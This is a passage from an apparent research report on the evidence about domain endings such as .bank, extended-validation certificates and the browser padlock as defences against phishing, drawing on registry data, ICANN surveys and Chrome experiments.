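The best-known case of displacement comes from China. The computer forensics researcher Gary Warner told Krebs on Security (2010) that before China tightened its rules, one person would typically register hundreds or thousands of .cn spam names a day. Krebs on Security also reported that in December 2009 the Chinese registry, CNNIC, stopped accepting registrations from individuals and required written applications with a business licence and an identity card.

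Spam that used .cn addresses then dropped quickly. In 2009 the security company Symantec had found .cn in 30% to 50% of all spam containing web addresses, according to eWeek's *Spammers May Be Hoping for Looser China Net Policies*. By February 2010 Russian domains were replacing them, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spammers move from China to Russia* (2010). Russia planned to require a copy of a passport or company papers to register a domain from 1 April. Yet in a later August, a third of the different domains that another security company, M86, saw in spam were still Russian, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

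The Chinese case is not clear evidence about vetting, because CNNIC also raised the minimum price of a name from about 15 cents to $10. Nosyk and colleagues mention the price rise in their summary of *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011). Either the vetting or the price rise might have been enough to make spammers who bought names by the thousand move elsewhere. The new rules affected honest holders too. According to CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations*, CNNIC demanded photo ID from existing holders and cancelled the registrations of those who didn't supply it. Total registrations in .cn fell. Most reports of the episode give each ending's share of spam, which can't show whether there was less spam overall or whether fewer people were deceived by it.

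When the new domains arrived, spammers moved to them without anyone tightening a rule. Korczyński, Wullink and colleagues (2018), in *Cybercrime After the Sunrise*, found that the total number of domain names used for spam stayed roughly constant from 2014 to 2016, while the number in older domains fell and the number in new ones rose. By the end of 2016 the new domains had 58.8% of the spam names. They had 526.6 spam names per 10,000 names, compared with 56.9 in the older domains. Korczyński and colleagues concluded that the new domains had "diverted" abuse from the old ones. If spammers want a roughly fixed number of names and don't mind which ending they have, a restricted domain can have little spam without reducing the total.

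Fraudsters can also hack existing sites instead of buying domain names. Szurdi and colleagues cite a multi-year study by Moura and others of phishing under the Dutch, Irish and Belgian country domains, which found that stricter registration rules push attackers towards existing sites. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) estimates that about a quarter of phishing domains were hacked sites. Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registry verified identities, criminals would turn to hacking and stolen identities.

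Denmark's .dk registry verifies the identity of registrants. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026) began from the hypothesis that most .dk phishing names would have foreign registrants, but about 82% had Danish ones, compared with 92% of popular .dk sites and 90% of unpopular ones. The study suggests that local criminals may be responsible. But the owner of a hacked Danish website is also a Danish registrant, and a criminal using a stolen Danish identity would appear to be one, so these percentages also fit what Nosyk and colleagues predict. The figures can't show whether the identity checks reduced phishing, which would require comparing .dk before and after the checks began.

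Anyone turned away from a restricted domain has many other domains to choose from. Buyers registered 85 million names in 2025 in the domains that ICANN oversees, excluding country codes, and 8.5 million of them (10%) had appeared on blocklists by 18 May 2026. Interisle treats this as a minimum. It expects the total to reach 10.1 million by the end of 2026, because some criminals leave names unused for months to make them look established. It then adds two unlisted names for every three listed ones, a ratio that ICANN's researchers found by tracing batches of names, for an estimate of 16.8 million, or 20%.

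The 10% estimate is much more reliable than the 20% estimate, which applies a ratio from one study to a whole year's registrations. The true figure is probably above 10%, though, because blocklists miss many abusive names. When the FBI published more than 332,000 names it had linked to FUNNULL, Interisle found only 56.6% of them on the blocklists it follows. Estimates also depend heavily on which blocklists a researcher uses. For November 2025, Interisle counted 299,369 phishing names, while the NetBeacon Institute, which uses fewer lists, counted 28,076.

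Even the minimum is about 23,000 malicious names a day, more than five times the number in all of .bank. Fraudsters also don't need to use the same ending as the organisation they imitate. Phishers who target Facebook's users often register .top names, although Facebook uses .com, according to *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025).

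## Whether people know and read domain endings

A fraudster who imitates a .bank site from a .top address succeeds when the customer doesn't know to expect .bank or doesn't notice that it is missing. Expecting the ending and noticing its absence are the factors *e* and *s* in the chain behind a positive mark. Surveys give a rough idea of *e*, and experiments with fake login pages give a rough idea of *s*.

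### What internet users told ICANN

ICANN hired the market research company Nielsen to survey internet users about domain endings in 2015 and 2016. The second survey, *Global Consumer Research* (2016), covered 5,452 people in 24 countries. All of them spent at least five hours a week online, so the results leave out the least experienced users.

On average, 73% of respondents wanted at least some restrictions on who can buy names under seven new endings such as .email, .club and .xyz, up from 67% in 2015. For .com, .net and .org the figure was 72%, up from 63%. 82% said that someone should check whether a buyer meets the conditions for an ending, and 80% said the same about credentials. Nielsen had asked whether such rules "should be enforced", so these last two figures measure what people want, not what they believe already happens.

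Nielsen also asked about particular endings:

| Ending | Strict restrictions | Some restrictions | No restrictions | Actual entry check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .bank | 50% | 36% | 14% | Banking licence |
| .pharmacy | 42% | 41% | 18% | NABP accreditation |
| .com | 28% | 40% | 33% | None |
| .xyz | 21% | 44% | 35% | None |

People distinguished between .bank and .xyz, but half did not choose strict rules for .bank. Two thirds wanted restrictions on .com, which has none. For the new endings, the question was about what restrictions people "would expect", but the answer options described what "should be required", so the figures mix expectations with wishes.

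Restrictions did not determine which endings respondents trusted. On average, 91% found .com, .net and .org very or somewhat trustworthy, compared with 45% for the seven new endings. Yet 70% of the same people said restrictions make an ending more trustworthy. When Nielsen asked what made an ending seem trustworthy, 36% mentioned its reputation, 24% having used it or seeing it used, and only 6% safety or security. People seem to trust .com because they know it, although anyone can buy a .com name.

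In the survey, 62% said they would be comfortable entering financial information on a .com site, but only 36% on a site with a new ending. ICANN's *Safeguards and Trust*, a draft chapter of a later review, counts this as behaviour that could indicate trust, though respondents only said how they would feel. Nielsen's question gave ".club or .bank" as examples of new endings, which grouped an open domain with one of the strictest, so the answers can't show whether people would have treated .bank differently. If they wouldn't have, a bank that left .com in 2016 gave up an ending its customers trusted for one that many of them were wary of.

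Nielsen did not ask whether people had heard of .bank or .pharmacy. Only 8% had heard of .coop, an old sponsored domain. Even this figure may be too high, because people claim to recognise endings that sound plausible. There is no .cairo top-level domain, but a fifth of the Egyptian respondents said they had heard of it, and 17% of those who knew any new ending said they had visited a .cairo site. Among one bank's customers, *e* could still be much higher than general awareness, since a bank that changes its domain normally writes to tell them.

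### Trust borrowed from a word

Most people also expect a site to match its domain ending. Nielsen asked whether sites under a descriptive ending such as .bank would have a direct relationship to it. Of those asked, 55% expected a very clear relationship and another 25% expected some relationship. Only 6% thought that just about any company could use such an ending.

Many people also assumed that someone enforces the restrictions. According to the draft chapter, more than 70% of respondents in 2015 trusted the companies that offer domain names to screen buyers of certain special names. In 2016, about 70% had moderate or high trust that restrictions would be enforced, although only 16% chose "high".

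Most registries don't require registrants to prove that they fit the ending, so a fraudster can benefit from the word. At least half of the North American respondents rated .photography as trustworthy, but only 6% had heard of it. Most of those who trusted it can't have been relying on its record or rules, so they were probably judging the word itself. One respondent, asked what would make an unfamiliar ending feel trustworthy, answered "Matching of the extension and the subject of the website." Anyone can create that match by buying a .photography name and putting photographs on the site.

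Misplaced trust in .photography probably does people little harm, but it would do more in a heavily abused domain such as .loan. Nielsen didn't ask about .loan, so the number of people who would trust it is unknown. Publicity for a strict domain could also lead people to trust lax ones. A customer who learns that only banks can use .bank may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that only lenders can use .loan.

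The final review, ICANN's *Competition, Consumer Trust, and Consumer Choice Review* (2018), concluded that the new domains programme had been "somewhat successful" in limiting its effect on consumer trust, but warned that critical data were in short supply. ICANN has not repeated the review, and its page *Competition, Consumer Trust and Consumer Choice* marks the stages of a second one as "N/A". The survey figures are therefore ten years old, and people have probably seen many more of the new endings since.

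### How many people look at the address

When searching for information, 29% of respondents said they didn't pay much attention to the domain ending, 34% said they went only to sites with domain names they knew, and 37% said they decided from other information in the search results. To find a website, 67% preferred to use a search engine and 20% preferred to type the address. When an open question asked how they judged whether a site was legitimate, 14% mentioned the domain name or its ending, and 18% said they didn't know how to tell.

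Finding a bank through a search engine is usually safe, because the real site tends to come first. But a customer who always searches for their bank by name may never learn that its address ends in .bank, and so would have nothing to compare with the address in a fraudulent message.

In November 2018, Thompson and colleagues tested what people notice in a web address by showing 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. The address begins like Google's own but belongs to the holder of tinyurl.com. Participants had to name the website, say how comfortable they would feel logging in, and explain why. Each saw one of seven address bar designs, either the one Chrome used at the time or one of six that used colour or layout to draw attention to the registrable domain.

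Asked to identify the site, 85% of participants said it was Google, 13% identified it correctly from its address, and 1% mentioned both names. People were most likely to feel comfortable logging in whichever design they saw, and the differences between the designs were not statistically significant (p = 0.83). One participant felt very comfortable because "the URL looks like a Google page should."

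The most radical design showed only tinyurl.com and hid the rest of the address. Of the people who saw it and gave a reason for their answer, 13% said they weren't sure the site was safe, compared with 2% for the ordinary design. Fewer said the page looked familiar (23% compared with 36%). But overall comfort did not differ significantly between people who saw the two designs (p = 0.50). With roughly 170 people per design, the survey could have missed a small benefit, though Thompson and colleagues think a large one is unlikely.

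Judging by the reasons participants gave, about 270 of the 1,180 (23%) thought something was wrong with the address, while 14% had identified it as a tinyurl.com address. The question about comfort may have prompted some participants to look again. People aren't asked that question when they open a real phishing page, so the 14% may be the better guide to everyday behaviour. But participants weren't risking a real password, and some people may be more careful when they are.

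The first worked example assumed that half of the people who expect the mark notice when it is missing. If only 14% did, the share of frauds stopped would be

0.2 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.8 ≈ 0.007,

or seven frauds in 1,000 instead of 24. This is only a rough substitution. Thompson and colleagues measured whether people can tell that a page isn't Google's, and missing a familiar ending could be easier or harder to notice.

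The trick in the survey also works against .bank. A fraudster who holds signin-help.net can create larkmoor.bank.signin-help.net without fTLD's approval. A customer who follows fTLD's advice to look for ".bank" will find it there. The customer instead has to check that the site's name ends in .bank, just before the first single slash, which is a harder rule to teach.

### Whether people can learn to read an address

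Few people seem to know that rule. In *What is this URL's Destination?*, Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020) showed 1,929 people 23 web addresses and asked where each would lead. Participants strongly tended to choose the organisation named in the address, wherever the name appeared. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found that people were confident they could tell whose site an address led to, but disguised addresses could fool them.

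Thompson and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study by Xiong and others in which telling people to look at the address bar modestly improved their detection of fraudulent sites. Highlighting the domain had no detectable effect. The instructions drew people's eyes to the address, but many still did not know how to interpret it.

A plain-language explanation helps people judge links better than a highlighted domain does. Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021), in *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, designed a report that describes a link's warning signs in ordinary words, and tested it on 153 people. Participants judged the safety of links correctly 65% of the time when they saw only a highlighted domain, 83% with a short summary and 93% with the full report. But they knew that their task was to judge links, whereas a customer in a hurry who suspects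 nothing has no reason to read a report, so accuracy in an ordinary inbox would probably be well below 93%.

Software can also make people check a link's domain before they continue. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested this with 2,673 participants. In one version they had to highlight the domain with the mouse, and in another they had to retype it. The tasks reduced successful phishing. Retyping also helps against misspelled names such as larkmor.com, because it makes people go through the letters one by one.

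People can pick out the domain correctly in these tasks and still not know whether it is the right one, a problem that a restricted ending could partly fix. A customer who has typed "larkmoor-accounts.com" has to remember whether the bank uses that name, larkmoor.com or larkmoorbank.com. If the customer knows that Larkmoor's address ends in .bank, the .com ending is enough to show that the address is wrong. This supports fTLD's case for a simple test, but only for customers who know that their bank has moved to .bank.

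### Links that hide the ending

Browsers don't always show the whole address. *Does "www." Mean Better Transport Layer Security?* (Alashwali, Szalachowski and Martin, 2019) describes how Chrome began hiding "www" and "m" at the start of addresses because Google considered them trivial. Safari hides "www" on phones. An address with "www" can lead to a different site from the same address without it, but hiding these parts leaves the ending visible, so it does little harm to .bank. Having less text to read may even help, though the tinyurl.com experiment suggests the gain would be small.

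Domain endings are harder to read in links on social media and in email. Li (2020) explains that Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and Google have for years rewritten links so that clicks pass through their own addresses first. Someone who inspects a rewritten link may therefore see the platform's address instead of the destination's. The reader can still check the browser's address bar after the page loads, but by then the page may already be showing a password form.

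Shortened links and QR codes hide the ending until the page opens. In the 2016 survey, 36% of respondents used link shorteners, and 49% had used QR codes, up from 43% a year earlier. Of the people who did not use short links, 30% said one reason was confusion about which website they would reach. Respondents were less wary of QR codes. When Nielsen asked for the safest way to reach a site that holds personal information, such as a bank's, 12% chose a QR code and 14% chose a saved bookmark. A bookmark goes to an address the user has already visited, while anyone can print a QR code that leads to a fake site.

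The most common answer to that question was an app (26%), ahead of typing the address (21%). Customers who open Larkmoor's app never see an address, so they can't check for the .bank ending. The app can still connect to the bank's .bank servers and benefit from the domain's technical rules. Customers who use the app for everything are also the least likely to remember the bank's web address when a fraudulent text message arrives.

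One advantage of rewritten links over a domain ending is that a platform can check the destination before the user gets there. A platform that knew Larkmoor used only larkmoor.bank could block a link to an imitation of its site on another domain. Like the automatic check in the earlier example, this works even for people who have never heard of .bank.

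## Extended-validation certificates

People who can't work out whose site an address leads to might still recognise a company's name. For about ten years, browsers displayed a website owner's legal name beside the address if the owner had an extended-validation (EV) certificate. Users could understand the name without knowing about domain endings, and a company in any trade could apply for a certificate. Google later tested the label on millions of people, so there is much better evidence about its effect on users than about the effect of .bank or .pharmacy.

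### What the authority checks

All certificate authorities follow the same guidelines for EV, which the CA/Browser Forum maintains. Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, describe a process with seven steps. If Larkmoor orders a certificate for larkmoor.com, the authority confirms that:

- the person ordering works for Larkmoor and has permission to buy the certificate;
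- government records list Larkmoor as an active company;
- it has existed for at least three years, or can supply extra documents;
- it has a real address in the country where it is registered;
- its phone number works;
- it controls larkmoor.com;
- its contact, when the authority calls, stands by the order.

This can take a few days to a few weeks. For *Extended Validation in the Dark Web*, Maimon, Wu and colleagues (2020) phoned eleven leading certificate authorities in the United States and Britain, which described similar steps, although the American ones looked for only six months of operation.

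The authority then puts the verified details in the certificate and signs it, so nobody can alter them. PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019), a protest by a trade body for certificate authorities, gives Bank of America's certificate as an example. The certificate identifies a Delaware corporation with registration number 2927442 and an office in Chicago.

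Browsers displayed little of the information in extended-validation certificates. Chrome and Firefox put the company's name and a two-letter country code next to the address, while Safari at one point showed the name instead of the address.

According to Thompson and colleagues, the main purpose of EV under the guidelines is to let a browser show users which legal entity they are dealing with. Combating phishing is secondary, and EV isn't meant to show that the company is honest or safe. Sellers were less careful about these limits. DigiCert's *Gaining Customer Confidence with EV Certificates* warned shops that nervous customers might abandon their carts, and offered browser cues reserved for EV as the remedy.

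### Correct names that mislead

In 2017 Ian Carroll, a security researcher then in high school, set up a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Typewritten's *Final part of phishing with EV* explains that each American state runs its own company register, so a name taken in Delaware may be free in Kentucky. Carroll then bought an EV certificate for his company from Comodo CA, a large certificate authority. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes him as saying that this took less than an hour of his time and cost about $177, including $100 for the company.

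Browsers then displayed the same company name for Carroll's site as for the real Stripe. His certificate listed Kentucky as the state of incorporation, but browsers didn't show the state, and few customers would know where the real Stripe is incorporated anyway. Willison (2017) pointed out in *12th December 2017* that Safari made the problem worse by showing "Stripe, Inc" in place of the address, so an attacker wouldn't even need a convincing lookalike domain.

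Carroll had broken no rules, and Helme stresses in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that the authority issued the certificate properly, since company names needn't be unique. But Comodo CA revoked it in 2018 because its terms forbid customers to impersonate others. Comodo CA (2018) then apologised and offered Carroll a new certificate, since he had used the site only to publish an essay about the problem.

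DigiCert (2018) says it automatically compares each EV order with certificates it has already issued, and normally asks the existing holder of a name to approve a second certificate for it. DigiCert refused Carroll a certificate for Stripe, but he needed only one authority to approve his request, which is the weakness Aas described.

Another researcher, James Burton, obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". A browser would have displayed those words beside the address of any site he put it on.

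Customers could also see an unfamiliar name on a genuine site. Thompson and colleagues cite mint.com, a personal finance site whose certificate named its owner, "Intuit Inc." In *Extended Validation Certificates are (Really, Really) Dead*, Hunt noticed that The SSL Store, which sells certificates, had one in the name of "Rapid Web Services". A careful customer might leave such a site for no good reason, or learn to ignore unfamiliar names.

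Maimon and colleagues evaded the checks altogether by buying three valid EV certificates for fictional companies. Two of the ten largest authorities in Britain and the United States issued them. The seller had used fraudulent papers to obtain real incorporation documents. Prices were $1,000 to $1,500 for a shop and $10,000 to $15,000 for a financial company. A different seller took the researchers' money, delivered a site with a domain-validated certificate and stopped replying. Criminals could therefore buy EV certificates, but three purchases are too few to tell how often they did.

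### The Chrome experiment

Thompson and colleagues tested whether people act differently without the label by hiding it from 1% of users of Chrome's stable channel, its ordinary public release. Another 1% kept the label as a control group. Each group contained millions of users, and the main data come from 15 to 28 January 2019.

People who no longer saw the label visited the same genuine sites at the same addresses, but saw only a padlock. The experiment therefore imitated a fake site that was perfect except for its certificate. If people relied on the label, some of them should have hesitated to log in or pay without it.

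| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | With label | Without label |
|---|---|---|
| Visits on which a form was submitted | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Offers of saved card details that were accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits on which a download began | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Visits that ended with the tab being closed | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Visits on which the site-information panel was opened | 0.25% | 0.02% |

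Only the last difference is statistically significant. For forms, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the label runs from a 0.30-percentage-point drop in submissions to a 0.37-point rise. Even a 0.30-point drop would be only about 0.7% of submissions (0.30 ÷ 43.45).

This result puts a rough limit on *e* × *s* × *w*, the last three factors in the chain described earlier, which are the chances that people expect a mark, notice its absence and walk away. Their product is probably no more than about 0.007 here, compared with 0.12 in the first worked example. If a fifth of frauds imitated organisations with EV certificates, the label would stop about one fraud in 700.

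The forms probably included search boxes and newsletter sign-ups, where nobody needs to be cautious. Saved card details measure trust better, but less precisely. The interval for them includes a fall of up to 1.21 points, or about 2.2%, and the measure leaves out anyone who gave up before reaching the payment form.

People opened the site-information panel by clicking the label or, if they weren't shown one, the padlock. The label got about twelve times as many clicks, but few people did anything once the panel was open. They inspected the certificate on about 22 of every million visits with the label and 17 of every million without it. Many of the clicks may have been accidents, because the label was larger than the padlock alone. People may also have been curious about the label without using it to make decisions. Thompson and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

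Thompson and colleagues found one result in favour of the label when they looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates, which they didn't name. At one site, people without the label made an average of 14.3 visits, compared with 18.6 for people with it. This 23% difference remained significant after correction for the 60 tests they had run. Four other sites also had fewer visits without the label, but those differences could be due to chance.

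These counts weren't adjusted for how much each person browsed, so the group without the label may have used the web less. Sites with EV certificates accounted for 6.18% of page visits in both groups, which suggests people weren't avoiding such sites in general. The label may still have mattered to the customers of one company.

### What the experiment can show about attacks

The experiment has a big advantage over a laboratory study because people were using their own accounts and money, and most didn't know anything had changed. It is strong evidence that the label's absence alone rarely makes people stop.

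In real attacks, many fake sites have a visibly wrong address, and a missing label might prompt someone to read the address and catch the fraud. The experiment couldn't detect this because every address in it was right. It also couldn't show whether people protected themselves in ways Chrome didn't record, such as by typing a throwaway password.

The experiment also removed the label from every site at once. Someone who noticed it missing from their bank, and then from PayPal, might reasonably have concluded that Chrome had changed. In a real attack, the label would be missing from only one site. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly people would react to a single missing label, though a large difference seems unlikely given how little behaviour changed.

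Phishing victims also usually reach a site through a message, while most people in the experiment were probably visiting sites in their usual way. The message might make victims more suspicious, or its urgency might make them less careful. No fraud took place in the experiment, so it can't show how much money the label saved.

Thompson and colleagues surveyed people about the attack that Carroll had demonstrated, in which a certificate shows the expected company name but belongs to a different company. They showed 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one. Some people saw the correct country code next to the company's name, some saw no code, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. Among those who explained their answers, no more than 8% of the Americans and 5% of the Britons remarked on an odd country code in any version. One who noticed wrote, "I never noticed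 the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 2% of people in any version mentioned the EV label in their reasons, while between 16% and 35% mentioned the padlock or another sign of encryption. As in the tinyurl.com survey, nobody was risking a real password, but Thompson and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on the label's influence because the question prompted people to think about safety.

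Earlier, much smaller studies had similar results. In one, with 27 people using Internet Explorer 7, the label didn't help participants detect two kinds of phishing, even after they had been taught about it. In another, with 28 people, nobody noticed the label in Firefox 3. Half noticed a more prominent design, but few seemed to use it when making decisions.

### The browsers remove the label

In 2018 Safari stopped displaying the name of the company holding the certificate and began to show the domain in green instead. In August 2019 Google announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) that Chrome would move the name into the site-information panel. Mozilla announced the same change for Firefox four days later. Chrome made the change in September and Firefox on 22 October.

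Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gives several reasons. People didn't appear to behave more cautiously when the label was altered or removed. The label also took up space, could display confusing company names, and conflicted with a wider plan to treat secure connections as normal instead of highlighting them. Google's staff acknowledged that no single study proved the label useless or beyond repair, and relied on the research as a whole. Thayer (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, gave similar reasons for Mozilla and added that nobody had fixed the problem of duplicate company names in the 18 months since Carroll's demonstration.

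Thompson and colleagues recommended that browsers interrupt people with a warning when a site looks suspicious, instead of relying on them to notice a missing name.

### The certificate industry's reply

The PKI Consortium objected that sites with EV certificates are very rarely fraudulent. Its best evidence was *Certified Phishing* (Drury and Meyer, 2019), a study by researchers at RWTH Aachen University. According to the consortium, the study found EV certificates on 0.4% of the phishing sites that had certificates and on 7% of harmless sites. The consortium also cited a February 2019 count in which none of 3,494 encrypted phishing sites had an EV certificate.

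Saltaformaggio and Konte compared 2,604,344 domains that had EV certificates with blocklists, malware traffic and posts on criminal forums, and linked 382 of them to abuse. They conclude that the true rate is below 0.013%, but their count gives 0.0147%, and the statistical test behind their conclusion subtracts the two rates in the wrong order. The correct rate is still tiny, and it may overstate abuse, because Sectigo's *New Research on EV SSL Security from Georgia Tech* notes that malware also contacts innocent sites, such as Apple's. Sectigo, formerly Comodo CA, helped pay for the study.

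These studies are good evidence that sites with EV certificates are clean, but a victim of phishing is usually looking at a site without one. The Aachen figures show how much a person can learn in each case. A site with the label is much less likely to be phishing, since the odds fall by a factor of 17.5 (7 ÷ 0.4). When the label is missing, the odds barely change:

0.996 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.07.

Someone who sees no label should think phishing only about 7% more likely than before, because 93% of harmless sites don't have the label either. A missing label is much stronger evidence for customers who know that their own bank has one. But the people in the Chrome experiment were visiting sites that normally had the label, and hardly any of them behaved differently without it.

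Phishers may also have avoided EV because they didn't need it. In the discussion after Thayer's announcement, Eric Rescorla argued that fraudsters choose the cheapest certificate that works, and that they might find EV worth paying for if users trusted it more. Doug Beattie of the certificate authority GlobalSign maintained that people are safer on EV sites, but conceded that his point was "not that EV sites don't get phished". Fraudsters often imitate banks, many of which had EV certificates.

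The consortium expected phishers to stay away even if the label became better known, because an authority would revoke a company's certificate after one campaign and refuse to issue it another. It said authorities were also building a shared list of offenders. Needing a new company for each campaign would make attacks more expensive, but registering one in Kentucky costs about $100. Investment scammers like those that FUNNULL supplied could afford even the $15,000 price that Maimon and colleagues found for a financial company.

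The consortium also argued that some users did notice the label, and that helping some people is better than helping none. The Chrome experiment can't rule out such a small benefit. But the people most likely to rely on the label were also the ones Carroll's "Stripe, Inc" could fool. The consortium blamed inconsistent designs for poor awareness, and proposed a common symbol and a campaign to explain it. It compared the label to a seat belt, which people notice when it's missing. But seat belts are in nearly every car, while only about one in sixteen page visits in Chrome was to a site with an EV certificate.

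### Europe brings the name back

The European Union has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2014 electronic identification law, eIDAS, provides for qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which link a website to a verified person or company. The 2024 revision requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the identity data in them.

Browser makers had objected for years. In July 2020, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Vivaldi set out their concerns about one proposed technical design in a document published by CCADB (2020), a database of certificate authorities. The later dispute was mostly about who decides which authorities to trust. A browser has a list of approved authorities, any of which can normally vouch for any address. If a dishonest authority issued a certificate for larkmoor.com to an eavesdropper, that person could read customers' traffic.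 Browser makers can protect users by removing the authority from the list, and they feared that the law would prevent this.

Mozilla warned that the revision of the EU's eIDAS regulations could weaken security and make state surveillance easier, according to Biometric Update's *Mozilla steps up its attack on revising EU's eIDAS regulations*. Internet Society's *Mandated Qualified Web Authentication Certificates (QWACs)* (2023) argued that procedural safeguards couldn't undo the harm from a bad certificate authority that governments had forced on browsers. The Internet Society wanted QWACs to show only who owned a site and to play no part in encryption.

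ESD (2023), a group of European trust-service experts, replied that critics had raised these arguments many times since 2021. It added that Mozilla was the only browser maker to sign a recent industry statement against the law, and that Firefox had only 3% of the market. Neither point shows that the security worry was wrong. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) reports that some supporters of the law called the critics' claims disinformation.

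The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) has eased some of these worries by allowing the identity certificate to be separate from the ordinary one and bound to it. *Who killed the EV cert?* (Lindsay, 2026) explains that a site can keep a free certificate for encryption and add a second one that contains the owner's name. If the browser uses the second only for the name, a dishonest issuer could mislabel a site but couldn't use that certificate to read its traffic.

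The regulation also states that it doesn't affect browsers' freedom to choose how they protect web traffic. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, wanted the rules to say explicitly that issuers of QWACs needn't join the browsers' own approval programmes, but the final text doesn't include this.

The regulation applies from 6 January 2027, and Lindsay, whose company sells services for these certificates, writes that browsers must support them from that month. The regulation sets standards for the certificates but not for where the name should appear on screen. The Chrome experiment suggests that almost nobody will see the name if a browser puts it in a panel that people have to open.

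Showing the company's name more prominently would not fix EV's other problems. Bozho, in *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, reports the objection that the EU is basically reinventing the EV certificate. Companies in different countries can share a name, as companies in Delaware and Kentucky can. A legal requirement could make the label more consistent across browsers, as the PKI Consortium had asked, but it would not necessarily make people aware of the label. For example, most Swedes had never seen the EU's compulsory logo for online pharmacies.

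## The browser padlock

The padlock appeared on far more sites than the EV label. It meant that the connection between the browser and the site was encrypted, so nobody on the network in between could read or change the data. It did not show who owned the site, but many people took it to mean that the site itself was safe.

### An encrypted connection

Browsers have shown a padlock since the early versions of Netscape in the 1990s, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). It appeared on sites that used HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that carries web pages. As late as 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, so the padlock marked the minority that took this precaution.

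The padlock also hinted that a site was honest, as long as few phishers had certificates. Authorities such as Let's Encrypt then made certificates affordable for the whole web, "including phishing operators", as Ma, Reynolds and colleagues write in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*. A security executive told SecurityWeek that in 2017 researchers had found attacks using more than 15,000 certificates that contained the word "PayPal". In *more than half of phishing sites use https*, the security company PhishLabs reported certificates on 46% of phishing sites at the end of 2018 and 58% in early 2019. By 2023 nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, according to Chromium Blog.

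Besides free certificates, PhishLabs pointed to the general growth of HTTPS, which browsers had encouraged by warning users when a site lacked it. A phishing page hidden on a hacked shop's website shows the shop's padlock. *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021) adds that certificate authorities' own practices may be one of the main contributors to HTTPS phishing.

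The padlock became weak evidence that a site was honest. In early 2019, 58% of phishing sites had one. If nine in ten genuine sites had one too, a visitor who saw a padlock should have lowered the odds of phishing by a factor of only roughly 1.6 (0.9 ÷ 0.58). Once nearly all phishing sites had a padlock, seeing one gave almost no evidence about fraud, though it still correctly indicated an encrypted connection.

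### What people thought it meant

In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users. They showed everyone a padlock and asked them to tick all the meanings they thought it had. Only 11% chose connection security alone. Another 59% chose it along with other meanings, and 30% chose only other meanings, such as protection from phishing.

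The 11% is a strict count. It leaves out anyone who ticked both "the connection to the website is secure" and "the website is secure", although the second phrase is vague and Chrome used to display the word "Secure" beside the address. The 51% who thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site are more worrying, because phishing relies on that belief.

Before this question, each participant had seen a picture of an unfamiliar online shop as it would look in Chrome, with a padlock, a neutral "tune" icon (the slider symbol often used for settings) or no icon. Participants rated the shop, said whether they would probably continue with an order, and explained how they had judged it.

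| Icon beside the address | Would continue with the order | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, among those who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 23% | 21% |
| None | 50% | 26% | 17% |

Among people who didn't mention the padlock, 63% would have continued when it was there and 61% when there was no icon. The icon therefore mattered almost entirely to the minority who mentioned it, but they said it mattered a lot.

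Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. This fits the worry that a misread mark makes people too trusting, but the comparison is uncertain. About 280 people mentioned the padlock when it was there. If 11% of them understood it, the 75% comes from only about 30 people, and the 13-point gap could be chance. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues report a statistically significant result, but their test covers 566 people, so it is unclear whether it tests this gap alone. People who trust easily may also tick more boxes, which could help explain the gap.

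The survey also has broader limits, because participants saw a still image of a shop, imagined the purchase, and were prompted by the questions to think about trust and security. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that real shoppers think less about the icon and are keener to finish their order.

### What people do when it disappears

People behaved very differently when they had a task to finish. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to do ordinary online banking. Some used their own accounts and others played an invented customer. In the third task, the researchers removed the padlock and the "https" from the login page. All 63 people whose behaviour they could confirm typed in the password, including 27 who were using their own accounts. Nobody mentioned the missing signs when asked about difficulties with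 the task.

Since none of the 63 people reacted, the true share who would have stopped is probably below 5%. However, most participants were students, and Internet Explorer 6, which they used, showed the padlock at the bottom of the window, away from the address. The bank had also taught its customers to look for a different sign, a picture each of them had chosen that appeared above the password box, and had repeatedly told them not to log in without it.

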